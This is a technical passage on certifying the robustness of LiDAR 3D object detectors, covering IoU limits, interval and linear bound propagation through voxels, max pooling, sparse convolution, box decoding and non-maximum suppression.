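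The pseudocode for this bound appears to use the wrong end of the vertical interval when it calculates the largest union. It uses the end nearest to the object's centre, but the theorem requires the farthest one. An implementation that followed the pseudocode could report an IoU bound that is slightly too high. The effect should be small on a flat road, where a vehicle's height above the ground hardly varies.

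### What an IoU limit allows

An IoU limit does not translate directly into a distance. If a predicted box has the right size and heading but is shifted lengthwise by a distance d, the two boxes share a length of L − d and together cover a length of L + d, where L is the length of the object. The IoU is therefore

IoU = (L − d)/(L + d).

A detector can place a 4.5 m car 1.5 m too far away and still reach an IoU of 0.5, or about 0.8 m too far away and still reach 0.7. For a 12 m bus, these errors are 4 m and 2.1 m.

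An error in the box's length can misplace its near end by more than a shift can at the same IoU. If the far end is correct and the IoU limit is t, the near end can be too far away by up to (1 − t)L when the box is too short, or too close by up to L(1/t − 1) when it is too long. The table gives the largest errors for the 4.5 m car when the width, height and heading are exact.

| IoU limit | Shifted away, right length | Near end missing, box too short | Near end too close, box too long |
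|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 m | 2.25 m | 4.50 m |
| 0.7 | 0.79 m | 1.35 m | 1.93 m |
| 0.9 | 0.24 m | 0.45 m | 0.50 m |

With an IoU limit of 0.5, a detector could miss the nearest half of a car and still satisfy the certificate. A box 1.5 m too close to the vehicle also has the same IoU as one 1.5 m too far away, but the first might cause unnecessary braking and the second might cause a collision.

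*Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (Deng, Qi and colleagues, 2021) found the same weakness in real driving data. The researchers enlarged the recording vehicle's outline by 80% and collected every case in Waymo's validation data where a detected box or the object's LiDAR points overlapped it. The mean IoU was 0.903 when both overlapped the outline and 0.904 when only one did, so IoU did not separate correct collision warnings from mistakes.

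Some benchmarks avoid IoU. nuScenes matches a box to an object if their centres are close enough, according to *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022). The limit is then a physical distance, but the match ignores the box's size. A box with the right centre but half the car's length would still match, even though it would place the near end 1.1 m too far away.

### Distance and coverage

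Deng and colleagues propose support distance error instead. They measure the shortest distances to the object's boundary, in the direction of travel and sideways, and compare them with the same distances to the predicted boundary. The error is positive when the prediction sticks out towards the vehicle's path and negative when it leaves part of the object uncovered. In the collision test, the mean error was 11 cm for correct warnings and 16 cm for mistakes.

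The researchers normally ignore the sign, but a certificate could keep it and set a strict limit only for the dangerous direction. The calculation is also simpler than for IoU. If x is the forward distance to the centre of a box entirely ahead of the vehicle, and r is its yaw relative to the direction of travel, the near end is at

x − (l |cos r| + w |sin r|)/2.

If the heading is exact and the centre distance and length are each known to within 20 cm, the near end is known to within 30 cm, whether the object is a car, a pedestrian or a bus.

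Even a labelled box is an imperfect reference for distance, because vehicles have rounded corners. Deng and colleagues measured a mean support distance error of 6 cm for labelled boxes within 5 m and 13 cm between 20 and 40 m. Detected boxes had errors of 11 cm and 21 cm over the same ranges. A certificate that keeps the near end within 30 cm of the labelled box must therefore also allow for the difference between the box and the real object.

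Coverage is the strictest requirement. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) calls a pedestrian detection safe only if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled one. A softer version measures the share of the labelled box that the prediction covers. *USC* (2022) combines this share with a penalty for boxes that appear farther away than the object. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports checking this measure against collision rates in a driving simulator. Coverage also needs a size limit, since a box the size of the whole scene would cover every object in it.

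A developer can also obtain coverage from an IoU guarantee by enlarging each box before the motion planner uses it. Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, prove how much enlargement this takes. If the IoU is at least α, multiplying the width and height of the predicted rectangle by

k = (2 − α)/α

always covers the object, and no smaller factor is enough in every case. The worst case is a box that is correct on three sides and too short on the fourth. Expanding it around its own centre wastes half of the added length on the side that was already correct.

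The proof concerns upright rectangles in a camera image, but it also holds for two boxes with the same heading seen from above. At an IoU of 0.5, the enlargement factor is 3, so a box of the car's true size would grow to 13.5 m by 5.4 m, wider than a typical traffic lane. At 0.7, the factor is 1.86. Schuster and colleagues show that the planner's usual safety margin can replace part of the enlargement. With a margin of 50 cm on each side of a box 1.8 m wide, the factor for the width falls from 1.86 to 1.30.

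Most of this enlargement is unnecessary if error limits for the individual edges are available. In the earlier example, each edge of the car's box was at most 20 cm off, so adding 20 cm on every side gives a box of 4.9 m by 2.2 m that is guaranteed to cover the car. If the same limits were first converted into the worst-case IoU of 0.71, and the enlargement factor were calculated from that, the box would be 8.2 m by 3.3 m.

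## Computing bounds through voxels and sparse convolutions

To certify a box, bound propagation must carry limits on the points through the whole detector to the box parameters. In the first half of the detector, most of the difficulty comes from sorting the points into voxels, because a tiny shift can move a point into a different voxel.

### Points near a cell wall

PointPillars divides a point's x and y coordinates by 16 cm and rounds down to find its pillar. Suppose a pillar spans 0 to 16 cm along one axis. A point at 15.9 cm belongs to this pillar, with an offset of +7.9 cm from its centre. If the point moves 2 mm to 16.1 cm, it belongs to the next pillar, with an offset of −7.9 cm. One of the encoder's inputs therefore changes by 15.8 cm, the first pillar loses a point, and the second may change from empty to occupied.

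Only points close to a wall can change cell. If each coordinate can shift by up to e and the cell has width w, a point stays in its cell along that axis as long as it starts at least e from both walls. For points spread uniformly, a share of 1 − 2e/w meets this condition. The share of points whose pillar is uncertain is therefore

1 − (1 − 2e/w)².

With shifts of up to 1 cm, the share of uncertain points is 23% for the 16 cm pillars of PointPillars. Voxels also have horizontal walls, which add a third factor for the height. *VoxelNet* (Zhou and Tuzel, 2017) and *SECOND* (Yan, Mao and Li, 2018) use voxels of 20 by 20 by 40 cm. *Multiscale Region-Based Convolutional Neural Networks for 3D Object Detection with LiDAR Sensors* uses smaller ones, of 5 by 5 by 10 cm. The table shows the share of uncertain points for each size. These are geometric estimates, not published measurements.

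| Cell | Shifts of up to 1 cm | Shifts of up to 2 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar, 16 × 16 cm | 23% | 44% |
| Voxel, 20 × 20 × 40 cm | 23% | 42% |
| Voxel, 5 × 5 × 10 cm | 71% | 98% |

Real points lie on surfaces, so they are not uniformly distributed. If the flat rear of a car is parallel to the pillar walls, either all of its points are within 1 cm of a wall along that axis, and therefore uncertain, or none are. The average over many cars stays the same. A flat road has the same effect at the horizontal walls between voxels.

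Each uncertain point could be in one of two pillars, or one of four near a corner. With k uncertain points, there are at least 2ᵏ ways to assign them to pillars. Even a scan of 10,000 points would have about 2,300 uncertain ones, far too many for a verifier to try every assignment.

Computing bounds is much easier if all the points shift together, for example because of a misaligned sensor. If the whole scan slides along one axis by up to 1 cm in either direction, each point crosses a voxel wall at most once. The k points that cross a wall then produce only k + 1 different assignments of points to voxels, and a verifier could bound each one separately.

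When points shift independently, a verifier can instead treat each uncertain point as an optional member of every cell it could reach. This is sound because it covers every possible assignment of points to cells, but it also covers impossible ones, in which a point is in two cells or in none, so the bounds are looser than necessary.

### Encoding a cell with optional points

The encoders in PointPillars and VoxelNet use each point's offset from the mean of the points in its cell. If n points stay in a cell and each can move by up to e along an axis, this offset can change by at most 2e(1 − 1/n). Plain interval arithmetic gives a bound of 2e, even for a cell with a single point, whose offset is always zero. Linear bounds avoid this overestimate because the mean is a linear function of the coordinates.

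Optional points make a point's offset from the pillar mean much more uncertain. Suppose a pillar spanning 0 to 16 cm contains one point at 2 cm and another at 15.5 cm, and each can shift by up to 1 cm. The first point is between 5.75 and 7.5 cm below the mean if the second stays in the pillar, and exactly at the mean if the second leaves. The verifier therefore has to allow any offset from −7.5 cm to 0, even though the first point moves by at most 1 cm.

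A verifier can find the limits of the mean without trying every subset of optional points. To get the highest mean, it can place all the certain points at their highest positions, then add optional points from the highest down for as long as each one raises the mean. The reverse procedure gives the lowest mean. This method and the rule for full cells below are derived from the encoder's definition, not taken from a published verifier.

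Limits on the number of points per cell cause another problem. PointPillars allows 100 points per pillar, while VoxelNet and SECOND allow 35 per voxel for cars and 45 for pedestrians and cyclists. A PointPillars configuration published by NVIDIA allows 32 per pillar. The limit has no effect on a cell if no allowed shift can push its point count above the limit.

When a cell contains more points than it has room for, its features depend on which points the detector drops. PointPillars selects points at random. Zhou and Tuzel shuffle the points first and ignore any that arrive after the voxel is full. Two runs on the same scan can therefore give different features, so a certificate has to cover every possible selection unless the developer fixes the random choices. A useful bound is still possible. If 120 points are certain to be in a pillar with room for 100, the detector drops 20 of them,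 so the largest feature value among the remaining points is at least the 21st largest of all 120.

Detectors also limit the total number of cells. PointPillars allows 12,000 pillars, more than the 6,000 to 9,000 that a KITTI scan normally occupies. NVIDIA's configuration allows 10,000 at inference, so a scan with 9,000 occupied pillars would exceed the limit if uncertain points occupied more than 1,000 new ones. Yan and colleagues describe a procedure that stops assigning points once it reaches the voxel limit, so a point that opens a new voxel early in the list could cause the detector to drop points from a distant part of the scan.

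Cells with few points also need care, because the detector fills their unused places with zeros. Zhou and Tuzel reset the features of these places to zero so that they do not affect the result. Without this reset, batch normalization, which rescales each feature and adds a learned constant, could give an unused place a positive value that becomes the maximum. A verifier has to treat unused places the same way the detector's code does.

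### Bounds for max pooling

The rest of the PointPillars encoder consists of a linear layer, batch normalization, ReLU and a maximum over the pillar's points (max pooling). Max pooling is the hardest of these to bound tightly. Lorenz and colleagues measured the gap between upper and lower bounds in each layer of a PointNet and found that it began to widen sharply after max pooling.

They built 3DCertify on DeepPoly, an earlier verifier that gives each neuron a linear upper and lower bound. For example, let y be the maximum of x₁, which lies between −1 and 0.25, and x₂, which lies between 0 and 1. DeepPoly gives

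x₂ ≤ y ≤ 1.

The upper bound is a constant, so it loses the connection between y and the inputs. 3DCertify separates the case where x₁ is larger from the case where x₂ is larger, and computes the convex hull of both. This gives two possible upper bounds, 0.2 + 0.2x₁ + x₂ and 0.25 + 0.75x₂. The first can reach 1.25 and the second only 1, so 3DCertify chooses the second:

x₂ ≤ y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75x₂.

If a later neuron computes y − x₂, this bound proves that the result is at most 0.25, which is the true maximum, while the constant bound allows values up to 1.

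The computation needed for a convex hull grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so 3DCertify splits the inputs to the maximum into groups of about ten, then takes the maximum of the group results. With groups of 4, 8 or 12, it certified the same 93.5% of 64-point objects against a rotation of up to 3° in either direction. The average time rose from 56 to 119 seconds per object, and groups much larger than 12 took over three hours.

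Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the convex hull with a formula. Their method, MaxLin, finds the input xᵢ with the highest upper limit uᵢ. If lᵢ is the lower limit of that input and uⱼ is the second-highest upper limit, then

y ≤ uⱼ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)(xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ),

unless xᵢ is always the largest input, in which case y = xᵢ. For the example above, this gives 0.25 + 0.75x₂ again. With more inputs, MaxLin needs no groups. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no other linear upper bound encloses a smaller volume for a ReLU followed by a maximum, given the standard linear bound for the ReLU. PointPillars applies the two operations in this order. Speed matters too, because a scan with 9,000 occupied pillars and 64 features per pillar requires 576,000 maxima.

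The table shows how many correctly classified ModelNet40 objects the methods certified. A separate PointNet handles each number of points, and each test used 100 objects. Each coordinate can shift independently by up to 0.005 in rescaled coordinates, or just over 1 cm on a complete car.

| Points per object | 3° rotation, DeepPoly | 3° rotation, 3DCertify | Shifts, 3DCertify | Shifts, MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
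| 16 | 95.1% | 97.5% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 32 | 94.0% | 94.0% | 58.5% | 64.6% |
| 64 | 91.3% | 93.5% | 40.7% | 47.7% |
| 128 | 72.2% | 81.1% | 11.4% | 14.8% |
| 256 | 51.1% | 66.7% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 512 | 39.3% | 49.4% | – | – |
| 1,024 | 28.1% | 37.1% | – | – |

MaxLin ran 1.7 to 2.6 times as fast as 3DCertify, but its largest gain in certified objects, at 64 points, was only about six. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the methods tied at 16 and 256 points because the shifts were too small to separate them. That is plausible at 16 points, but at 256 points, where both methods certified under 5% of objects, the shifts were more likely too large for either to handle.

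Rotation is easier to certify than independent shifts of each point because it has only one parameter. 3DCertify split the range of angles into 2° slices and certified each one, covering rotations of up to ±60° for 95.7% of 64-point objects. Independent shifts of 64 points have 192 parameters, so splitting each range in half would create 2¹⁹² cases.

3DCertify also scales well when computing where rotated points can go. It approximates each coordinate by a linear function of the angle, using a first-order Taylor expansion, and bounds the error. This takes about a tenth of a second for 300,000 points. However, a detector must then assign the rotated points to cells. A 3° rotation about the sensor moves a point 20 m away by about 1 m, or more than six pillar widths. Rotating only a car by 3° about its own centre still moves its corners by about 13 cm.

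### Training a network for tight bounds

The number of certified objects also depends heavily on how the network was trained. Lorenz and colleagues compared three training methods and two ways of combining the points for shifts of up to 0.01. The table gives results for 64 and 256 points, and the certified share again counts only correctly classified objects.

| Pooling | Training | Accuracy, 64 / 256 points | Certified, 64 / 256 points |
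|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Ordinary | 85.7% / 86.1% | 0% / 0% |
| Maximum | Adversarial | 84.4% / 85.6% | 22.2% / 3.2% |
| Maximum | Interval bounds | 77.6% / 79.1% | 91.4% / 84.7% |
| Average | Ordinary | 81.9% / 84.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Average | Adversarial | 80.1% / 80.7% | 47.7% / 43.7% |
| Average | Interval bounds | 72.7% / 72.6% | 85.3% / 76.7% |

Adversarial training uses attacked inputs as training examples. Interval-bound training computes the worst-case output with interval arithmetic and adjusts the network to keep that output correct. This favours weights that produce narrow intervals.

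With max pooling and interval-bound training, a network for 2,048 points reached an accuracy of 77.4%, and 3DCertify certified 94.9% of the correctly classified objects, which gives a certified accuracy of about 73%. Certification is therefore possible with a large number of points, but only with some loss of ordinary accuracy.

DeepPoly can represent an average exactly, which helps explain why average pooling did better after adversarial training. But interval arithmetic is less precise for averages than for maxima, and max pooling did better after interval-bound training. The same trade-off could affect voxel detectors that average the points in each voxel, such as the multiscale detector with 5 cm voxels.

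In one respect, the PointPillars encoder should be easier to certify than these classifiers. It has one linear layer before the maximum instead of five, and most of its pillars contain few points. It also has no T-Nets, the small networks PointNet normally uses to align its input. Lorenz and colleagues had to remove the T-Nets because verifiers based on linear bounds could not handle them efficiently.

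Interval bounds for a maximum also extend to points that may or may not be in the cell. The lower limit uses only the points certain to be there, and the upper limit uses every point that could be. If no point is certain, the lower limit is zero, because an empty pillar has only zeros and ReLU features cannot be negative. This rule is also derived from the encoder's definition.

### Sparse convolution and uncertain cells

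In PointPillars, uncertain occupancy affects only the feature intervals. The convolutions that follow are dense, so they compute a value for every cell, including empty ones. A verifier for image networks could in principle process these intervals without special handling for point data.

SECOND uses sparse convolutions, which skip empty cells. Its voxel grid for cars has about 1.4 million cells, of which a KITTI scan occupies only 5,000 to 8,000. Sparse convolution is also common in segmenters. *An Empirical Study of Training State-of-the-Art LiDAR Segmentation Models* (2024) describes it as arguably the most critical building block of the best voxel-based segmenters.

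As Adamopoulos, Poulopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Spira*, explain, sparse convolution first builds a kernel map, a list of which input cells contribute to which output cells and through which weights. It then uses the map to calculate the features. A point that changes cell can therefore change the connections in the network as well as the numbers passing through them. In the form given by *Multiscale Latent-Guided Entropy Model for LiDAR Point Cloud Compression* (2022), the value of an output cell u is

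yᵤ = Σ Wᵢ xᵤ₊ᵢ,

where the sum includes only occupied neighbours.

An ordinary sparse convolution calculates every output cell whose kernel window contains an occupied input cell. *SpOctA* (2023) describes the submanifold sparse convolution, which calculates an output cell only if the same cell is occupied in the input. SECOND has two stages, each with several submanifold layers followed by an ordinary sparse layer that reduces the vertical resolution.

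A sound rule for uncertain cells can be derived from these definitions, though it is not a published method. The rule assigns zero to every empty cell and an interval that includes zero to any cell that may be empty. It then calculates each output interval as for a dense convolution, including any added constant and the ReLU. It keeps this interval if the output cell is certain to be active, replaces it with zero if the cell is certain to be inactive, and widens it to include zero if the cell may be either. If the input intervals are sound, so are the output intervals, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

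For example, consider a one-dimensional row of cells and a submanifold convolution with weights ¼, ½ and ¼. Every cell up to and including cell 4 is certain to be occupied and has the value 1. Another point, also with the value 1, lies near the boundary between cells 5 and 6 and could be in either. All cells after cell 6 are empty. The table compares the true outputs of two such layers with the intervals the rule gives.

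| Layer | Cell | Point in cell 5 | Point in cell 6 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.75 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 to 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.9375 | 0.625 | 0.625 to 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.625 | 0 | 0 to 0.9375 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.625 |

Treating the layer as a dense convolution would be unsound. In the first layer, this would give cell 5 an interval from 0.25 to 1, because cell 4 always contributes 0.25. But when the point is in cell 6, the submanifold layer does not calculate cell 5, so the cell's true value is zero, which is outside the interval.

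The sound intervals are too wide because they allow cells 5 and 6 to be occupied at the same time. A verifier that required the point to be in exactly one of them could lower the upper bound for cell 5 in the first layer from 1 to 0.75, the true maximum. Calculating both cases separately would give exact results, but the number of cases would double with each uncertain point.

### How uncertainty spreads with depth

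Each layer in the example spreads the uncertainty one cell further, from cell 4 to cell 3 and then to cell 2. Submanifold layers leave empty cells empty, so the uncertainty can spread only through cells that are or may be occupied. An ordinary sparse layer would also spread it into empty space, because cell 7 becomes active if the point is in cell 6.

In a real scan, uncertain cells are so common that they soon affect almost every output. After two layers with 3 × 3 × 3 weights, each output can depend on a block of 5 × 5 × 5 voxels. Suppose 12 of these voxels are occupied, with one point each. Under the earlier assumption of uniform positions, the chance that all 12 points are certain to stay in their voxels is 4% for the voxels in SECOND and about three in ten million for voxels of 5 by 5 by 10 cm. Avoiding uncertain cells is practically impossible, so certification depends on keeping the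 intervals narrow.

The effect in the example shrinks with distance because the weights are positive and add up to 1. In general, the width of an output interval before the ReLU is the sum of the input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If these absolute values add up to 2, the width can double in each layer. Over the 16 layers of 3 × 3 convolutions in PointPillars, it could grow by a factor of 65,536.

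Linear bounds slow this growth, but they take a lot of computation. MaxLin took about three hours to find the largest certifiable perturbation for a 64 × 64 pixel image on a seven-layer network with about 700,000 neurons, running 15 checks of about 12 minutes each. The bird's-eye image in PointPillars alone has 20 times as many values as that network has neurons, and MaxLin's running time can grow with the cube of a layer's size. Plain interval arithmetic takes only about as much computation as two ordinary runs of a network, so interval-bound training seems more practical for a full scan, although the evidence for it comes from single objects. Neither 3DCertify nor MaxLin covers voxel grids or sparse convolution, and it is unclear whether anyone has published a verifier that does.

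Changing the detector could also make certification easier. Larger cells reduce the number of uncertain points, but they blur small objects. The detector could instead share each point between neighbouring pillars, with weights that fall steadily to zero as the point moves away from a pillar's centre. For 16 cm pillars, a 1 cm shift along one axis would then change each weight by at most one sixteenth, whereas the current method can switch it from 0 to 1. The encoder would also have to use these weights when it calculates the mean of each pillar. This change would suit PointPillars, which uses dense convolutions, better than SECOND, whose submanifold layers would still switch on as soon as a voxel became occupied.

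## Computing bounds through box decoding and non-maximum suppression

Once a verifier has bounded the detector's last feature map, it can bound every raw number the box head produces. The remaining steps decode these numbers into boxes and delete most of them. Decoding is ordinary arithmetic and fairly easy to bound, but deletion is harder because it consists of yes-or-no choices, so a tiny change in one score can replace one box with another.

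### Centre and size

Anchor-based LiDAR detectors usually decode the centre and length of a box as

x = xₐ + d tₓ and l = lₐ exp(tₗ),

where tₓ and tₗ are raw outputs, xₐ and lₐ are the anchor's position and length, and d is the diagonal of its footprint. The other centre coordinates work like x, except that the height correction scales with the anchor's height. Width and height work like length.

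For an anchor 3.9 m long and 1.6 m wide, d is 4.22 m, so an uncertainty of 0.05 in tₓ moves the centre by up to 21 cm. The same uncertainty in tₗ changes the length by a percentage, because decoding multiplies the anchor's length by the exponential of tₗ. The table shows the effect when tₗ is centred on zero and the real object is also 3.9 m long. The last column assumes that everything except the length is exact.

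| Uncertainty in tₗ | Shortest box | Longest box | Lowest IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | 3.71 m | 4.10 m | 0.95 |
| ±0.1 | 3.53 m | 4.31 m | 0.90 |
| ±0.5 | 2.37 m | 6.43 m | 0.61 |
| ±1 | 1.43 m | 10.60 m | 0.37 |

The exponential function is increasing, so these limits are exact for the given interval. If the raw outputs for length, width and height can each be off by up to e, the lowest IoU is exp(−3e). To guarantee an IoU of 0.7, each raw size output must stay within about 0.12 of its correct value, even with a perfect centre and heading.

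If the verifier treats tₓ and tₗ separately, an uncertainty of 0.05 in both allows the near end of a box facing along the x-axis to be about 31 cm too close, even if the two errors always cancel. Linear bounds can avoid this. The straight line joining the exponential curve's end points gives an upper bound, and any tangent to the curve gives a lower bound. The upper line overestimates the length by at most half a centimetre at ±0.05, but by up to half a metre at ±0.5.

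### Yaw

Some detectors predict the sine and cosine of the yaw as two separate outputs and recover the angle from both. If the sine output lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and the cosine output between 0.9 and 1.1, the yaw is within 6.3° of zero. If the cosine output instead lies between 0.2 and 0.4, with the same sine interval, the yaw can be up to 27° from zero. If both intervals contain zero, the box could face in any direction.

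A different problem occurs when the cosine output lies between −1.1 and −0.9. The yaw is then between 173.7° and 186.3°, but software usually reports angles from −180° to 180°. This splits the possible values between opposite ends of the scale, and the only single interval that contains them all is nearly the full circle. A verifier that used this interval would have to allow for a car standing across the road, so it could guarantee very little overlap. It can instead store the interval as 173.7° to 186.3°, since the corners of the box depend only on the sine and cosine of the yaw.

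Other detectors, including SECOND, train the yaw output on the sine of its error. This sine is zero for a correct box and also for one facing backwards, so the detector needs two additional scores, one for each direction bin, to tell front from back. If the intervals of these scores overlap, both headings are possible, and a verifier should keep two narrow yaw intervals, 180° apart, instead of joining them. Turning a rectangle by 180° gives the same rectangle, so the IoU guarantee still holds, but the heading is no longer guaranteed, and a motion planner could mistake a car driving away for an oncoming one.

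The bins can also fail near their boundary. If the decoder folds the yaw into half a turn before applying the bin, a raw angle of 179° stays at 179°, but 181° becomes 1°. The reported heading then reverses as the raw angle crosses 180°, unless the bin changes at the same point.

### Score threshold and top-k selection

The detector next discards boxes with low scores. It usually computes each score by applying a sigmoid function, which maps any raw output to a value between 0 and 1. Because the sigmoid is increasing, a raw output between −0.3 and 0.7 gives a score between 0.43 and 0.67. A box with these bounds always passes a threshold of 0.4 and never passes a threshold of 0.7. If the threshold is 0.5, the verifier can't determine from these bounds whether the box passes.

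Many detectors also keep only the k highest-scoring candidates, which saves time in the next step. A candidate is certain to be kept if fewer than k others could match or exceed its lowest possible score. It is certain to be discarded if at least k others always score higher. Suppose k is 100, 90 candidates are certain to be kept, and 40 more have overlapping score intervals around the cut-off. Ten of the 40 will be kept, but the verifier cannot determine which ten, so all 40 remain undecided.

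### A sound version of non-maximum suppression

*A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) describes the standard NMS algorithm, which uses a score threshold η and an overlap limit τ:

1. Delete every candidate with a score below η.
2. Move the highest-scoring remaining candidate to the output list.
3. Delete every remaining candidate whose IoU with that box exceeds τ.
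4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no candidates remain.

In other words, NMS keeps a candidate if its score reaches η and no higher-scoring box that NMS also keeps overlaps it by more than τ. This rule leads to a sound procedure for candidates whose scores and overlaps are known only as intervals. It is a derivation from the algorithm, not a published method. Every candidate starts as undecided, and the verifier applies two rules until no label changes:

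- A candidate is surely removed if its highest possible score is below η, or if a surely kept box always scores higher and always overlaps it by more than τ.
- A candidate is surely kept if its lowest possible score is at least η and no other candidate threatens it. Another candidate is no threat if it is surely removed, always scores lower, or never overlaps the first by more than τ.

If the detector also uses top-k selection, a candidate that might be dropped at that step cannot be labeled surely kept, and one that is always dropped is labeled surely removed. The procedure is sound because each new label is correct for every allowed perturbation as long as the intervals and earlier labels are correct.

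The overlap intervals are harder to compute than the IoU bounds for a labelled object, because both boxes can move. For two upright rectangles, the lowest IoU still occurs with every edge at one end of its interval, but this means checking 2⁸ = 256 combinations instead of 16. The highest IoU can occur inside the intervals, where two edges line up. A simple upper bound divides the largest possible intersection by the smallest sum of the two box areas, minus that same intersection. Neighbouring candidates tend to move together because they depend on many of the same points, so treating them as independent makes both bounds looser than necessary.

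### Three boxes in a traffic queue

Suppose two cars are queued with their centres 5 m apart. The detector produces a good box for each car (A and C) and a poor box (B) that covers part of both. All three boxes are 4.5 m long and have the same width, height and heading. B is centred 2.8 m from A and 2.2 m from C. The score intervals are 0.82 to 0.98 for A, 0.62 to 0.78 for B and 0.52 to 0.68 for C. The score threshold is 0.3 and the overlap limit is 0.2. The table gives the IoU of each pair of boxes when the centres can shift lengthwise.

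| Pair | No shift | Shifts of up to 5 cm | Shifts of up to 15 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.23 | 0.22 to 0.25 | 0.18 to 0.29 |
| B and C | 0.34 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.41 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With shifts of up to 5 cm, the procedure determines whether each box is kept or removed. A is surely kept because nothing can outscore it. B is surely removed because A always scores higher and always overlaps it by more than 0.2. C is surely kept because B, which could outscore it, is surely removed first. A verifier that ignored this order and assumed that any overlapping box with a possibly higher score could suppress C would fail to certify C.

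With shifts of up to 15 cm, A is still surely kept, but its overlap with B may fall below the limit, so B becomes undecided. C then becomes undecided too, because B could survive and delete it. This deletion can actually happen, so the result is not just due to a loose bound. If A and B move 3.1 m apart and the scores stay at the middle of their intervals, NMS keeps B and deletes C. The detector loses the second car because the overlap between two other boxes changed. B can't substitute for C, since their IoU is at most 0.41.

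The labels are still loose, because they allow between one and three boxes in the output when there are always two, A and either B or C. A verifier could show this by treating the case where A deletes B separately from the case where it does not.

This kind of chain cannot connect two separate cars at the PointPillars overlap limit of 0.5, because one box cannot overlap both by that much. Chains can still form among the many candidate boxes for a single car.

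### Thousands of candidates

Splitting into cases works for three boxes but not for a full scan. If each of 50 objects had one undecided choice, there could be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible outputs. The order of the scores matters too, and ten candidates with overlapping score intervals can have over 3.6 million orders. A verifier can avoid many of these cases by handling distant objects separately, but top-k selection makes even distant objects depend on each other.

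A guarantee for the whole list of detections fails if it fails for any one of them. If a verifier had a 98% chance of certifying each object, independently of the others, it would certify all 50 objects in a scan 36% of the time. Ruling out false boxes requires checking every candidate box. *Daedalus* (2019), a paper on attacking NMS, reports that the image detector YOLO-v3 outputs 10,647 candidates. If a verifier proved that 99.99% of the 110,000 candidates in PointPillars stay below the score threshold, the other 11 could still produce false boxes.

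NMS also removes duplicates only if they overlap enough. For example, two boxes for the same car might each be 4.5 m long, with centres 32 cm apart and an IoU of 0.87. If a perturbation lowered both raw length outputs by 2, each box would shrink to a length of 61 cm and their IoU would fall to 0.31. NMS with an IoU limit of 0.5 would then keep both.

### Certifying before NMS

One way to avoid these cases is to certify only the candidates before NMS. The verifier shows that, for every perturbation, at least one candidate has the right class, a high enough score and an IoU of at least t with the object. But NMS may then delete that candidate and keep a higher-scoring one in a worse position.

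The damage has a limit. The box that replaces the certified candidate must overlap it by more than τ, so the triangle inequality for 1 − IoU guarantees that the replacement's IoU with the object is above

t + τ − 1.

With t = 0.7 and τ = 0.5, this is only 0.2. A replacement for a 4.5 m car could be 2.3 m out of place. With τ = 0.2, as in the queue, the formula gives no guarantee. The result also assumes that NMS compares only boxes of the same class and that the candidate survives top-k selection.

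The best-documented proofs for image detectors stop at this point. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the reduced YOLOv2 network with 845 candidates. The network outputs 25 numbers for each candidate, 21,125 in total, and the property applies to these raw outputs. The table shows how many of the 72 test cases each verifier proved.

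| Verifier | Cases proved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 66 | 91.7% |
| Vibecheck | 64 | 88.9% |
| NeuralSAT | 64 | 88.9% |
| PyRAT | 50 | 69.4% |
| SuperSimple | 8 | 11.1% |

No verifier found a violation, so the six cases that α,β-CROWN did not resolve may also be robust. The competition's six-hour limit allowed an average of at most five minutes per case. The results are strong, but the conditions were favourable because the team behind α,β-CROWN designed the benchmark, kept the network small to make verification easier, and trained it against attacks.

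The cctsdb-yolo benchmark in the same competition has 39 cases. Four verifiers solved all of them, proving the property in 11 and finding violations in 28. Ladner and colleagues had not received a description of the benchmark's networks and properties, so it is hard to say what this result means for detectors.

In 2024, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues named NMS and standard YOLO models as future work for VerifIoU. They also considered a second network that locates the corners of the runway in an image cropped around the detected box. They combined the two stages by taking the smaller of the perturbations that each could tolerate. For pixel noise, this reduced the limit from 0.0002 to 0.00000001. Even this smaller limit does not prove that the combined system is robust, because the perturbation can also change the crop, and the proof for the second network would have to cover every crop the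 first could produce. Two-stage LiDAR detectors such as PointRCNN have the same problem when their second stage refines boxes selected by the first.

### Requiring only one adequate box

The specification can instead include NMS but ignore which candidate it keeps. Suppose two candidates for a car lie 16 cm on either side of its true centre, with scores of 0.90 and 0.88, each uncertain by 0.03. Either could outscore the other, so the three-label procedure leaves both undecided and cannot certify a detection. Yet both boxes have an IoU of 0.93 with the car, and NMS always keeps one of them unless less accurate boxes suppress both.

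A verifier can prove this by finding one candidate g that always has the right class, an adequate position and a score above the threshold. As before, g must also be certain to pass top-k selection. The verifier then checks every candidate that might be inadequate and is not certain to be removed. Each of these must always score below g or never overlap g by more than τ. Under these conditions, NMS either keeps g or deletes it in favour of another adequate box. The verifier only has to compare g with its neighbours, not enumerate all possible orders.

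In the queue example, C still correctly fails this test when the shifts reach 15 cm, because B is inadequate and can delete C. The test does not cover extra boxes, so a certificate would need a separate limit on their number.

### Heat-map heads

Detectors such as CenterPoint can avoid much of the problem by choosing peaks in a heat map, a grid of scores for object centres. A cell typically counts as a detection if its score reaches the threshold and none of its eight neighbours scores higher. This rule does not use IoU, and a higher-scoring neighbour rules out a cell whether or not that neighbour is itself a detection. Uncertainty about whether one cell is a detection therefore does not affect the decision for another.

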